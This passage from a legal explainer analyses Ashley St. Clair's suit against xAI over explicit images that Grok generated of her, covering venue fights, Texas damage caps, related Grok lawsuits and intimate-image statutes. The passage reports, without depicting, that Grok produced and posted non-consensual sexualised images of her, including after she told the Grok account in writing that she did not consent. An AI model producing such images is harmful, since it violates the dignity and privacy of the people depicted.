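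xAI's own suit is before Judge Reed O'Connor in the Northern District of Texas. The company is seeking $75,000 for breach of its terms of service, according to a CNN report carried by the television station KEYT. The figure may not reflect any real loss, since a federal court can hear a contract dispute between citizens of different states only if more than $75,000 is at stake. In April St. Clair asked O'Connor to dismiss the suit as "jurisdictional bullying", Law360 reports, and on 10 August xAI asked him to keep it alive.

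That August filing is the latest reported step in either case. No outcome of the Second Circuit petition appears to have been reported, and no court seems to have ruled on whether xAI is liable. Unless the Second Circuit intervened, both cases should now be in Texas, which would leave xAI's suit little to achieve beyond making St. Clair pay for having sued in New York.

Other people suing xAI or X have had mixed results over the same kind of clause:

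- In an unopposed motion in *Anthony Trupia v. X Corp. et al* (2026), a California federal judge sent a case to Texas, relying on a November 2025 decision that X's terms bound another user.
- On 13 August, a California judge kept a privacy suit against xAI because Grok's sign-up and chat screens did not make the terms conspicuous enough, as Law360's *XAI Can't Send Grok User's Privacy Suit To Texas, Judge Says* reports.
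- On 28 September, another refused to pause or transfer the class action over Grok's deepfakes, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*.

The August ruling would help St. Clair only if xAI relied on Grok's terms. xAI seemed to do so when it argued that she accepted them by asking Grok to remove images. The ruling would help less against X's terms, because she has been a paying X user. In the class action, xAI said the plaintiffs had clicked "Got it" on a notice of the updated terms and kept using their accounts, according to KQED. The plaintiffs' lawyers replied that xAI had produced no screenshot of either sign-up screen.

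Where the case is heard could affect the result. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, told KQED that X is "basically" judge shopping, since its clause sends users to a district that does not include its headquarters. KQED also reported that Judge O'Connor has presided over two other Musk-related suits and disclosed Tesla stock in 2023. This does not show that he would treat St. Clair unfairly, but it helps explain why both sides have put so much effort into the dispute over venue.

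The transfer could also lead a court to apply Texas law, which usually limits punitive damages. The limit is twice the economic loss plus the award for other harm, counting at most $750,000 of that award, and it is never less than $200,000. If a jury gave St. Clair $50,000 for lost income and $500,000 for distress, it could add at most $600,000 in punitive damages. New York has no such general limit.

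### Other routes to damages

The press accounts of St. Clair's complaint do not list a claim under any law that directly addresses intimate images. Under such a law, a plaintiff does not have to argue that a chatbot is a defective product.

| Law | What the defendant must have known | Money available |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2022 federal right to sue | That she did not consent, or recklessly disregarded it | Actual losses or a fixed $150,000, plus legal fees |
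| New York's 2020 law on sexual deepfakes | That she did not consent, or should have known it | Compensatory and punitive damages, and legal fees |
| DEFIANCE Act, a bill | Requires knowing conduct | $150,000 to $250,000 |

Her reports would help her more under these laws than in most of her product claims. The central question is whether the publisher knew that she had not consented, and she told the Grok account in writing that she had not. She would have a strong case over any explicit picture the account posted afterwards, if a court treats a message to the account as notice to xAI.

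The 2022 law shares the Act's definition, so it also leaves out ordinary bikini pictures, and it is unsettled whether it covers deepfakes at all. New York's law expressly covers realistic computer-generated nudity, so it looks like the best fit of the three for the most explicit pictures, although xAI might dispute whether it applies if the case is decided in Texas. Section 230 would still be an obstacle because it has no general exception for private claims over intimate images, so St. Clair would have to show that Grok's pictures are xAI's own content.

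Baldocchi explains that the DEFIANCE Act, which the Senate passed on 13 January 2026, would let victims sue people who knowingly produce or distribute sexually explicit digital forgeries, as well as some who solicit or possess them. That would include the users who asked for the pictures, if St. Clair could identify them. After the Senate vote, the bill still needed House approval and the president's signature. Even if it becomes law, it will probably not cover what Grok posted that January, because courts presume that new laws are not retroactive.
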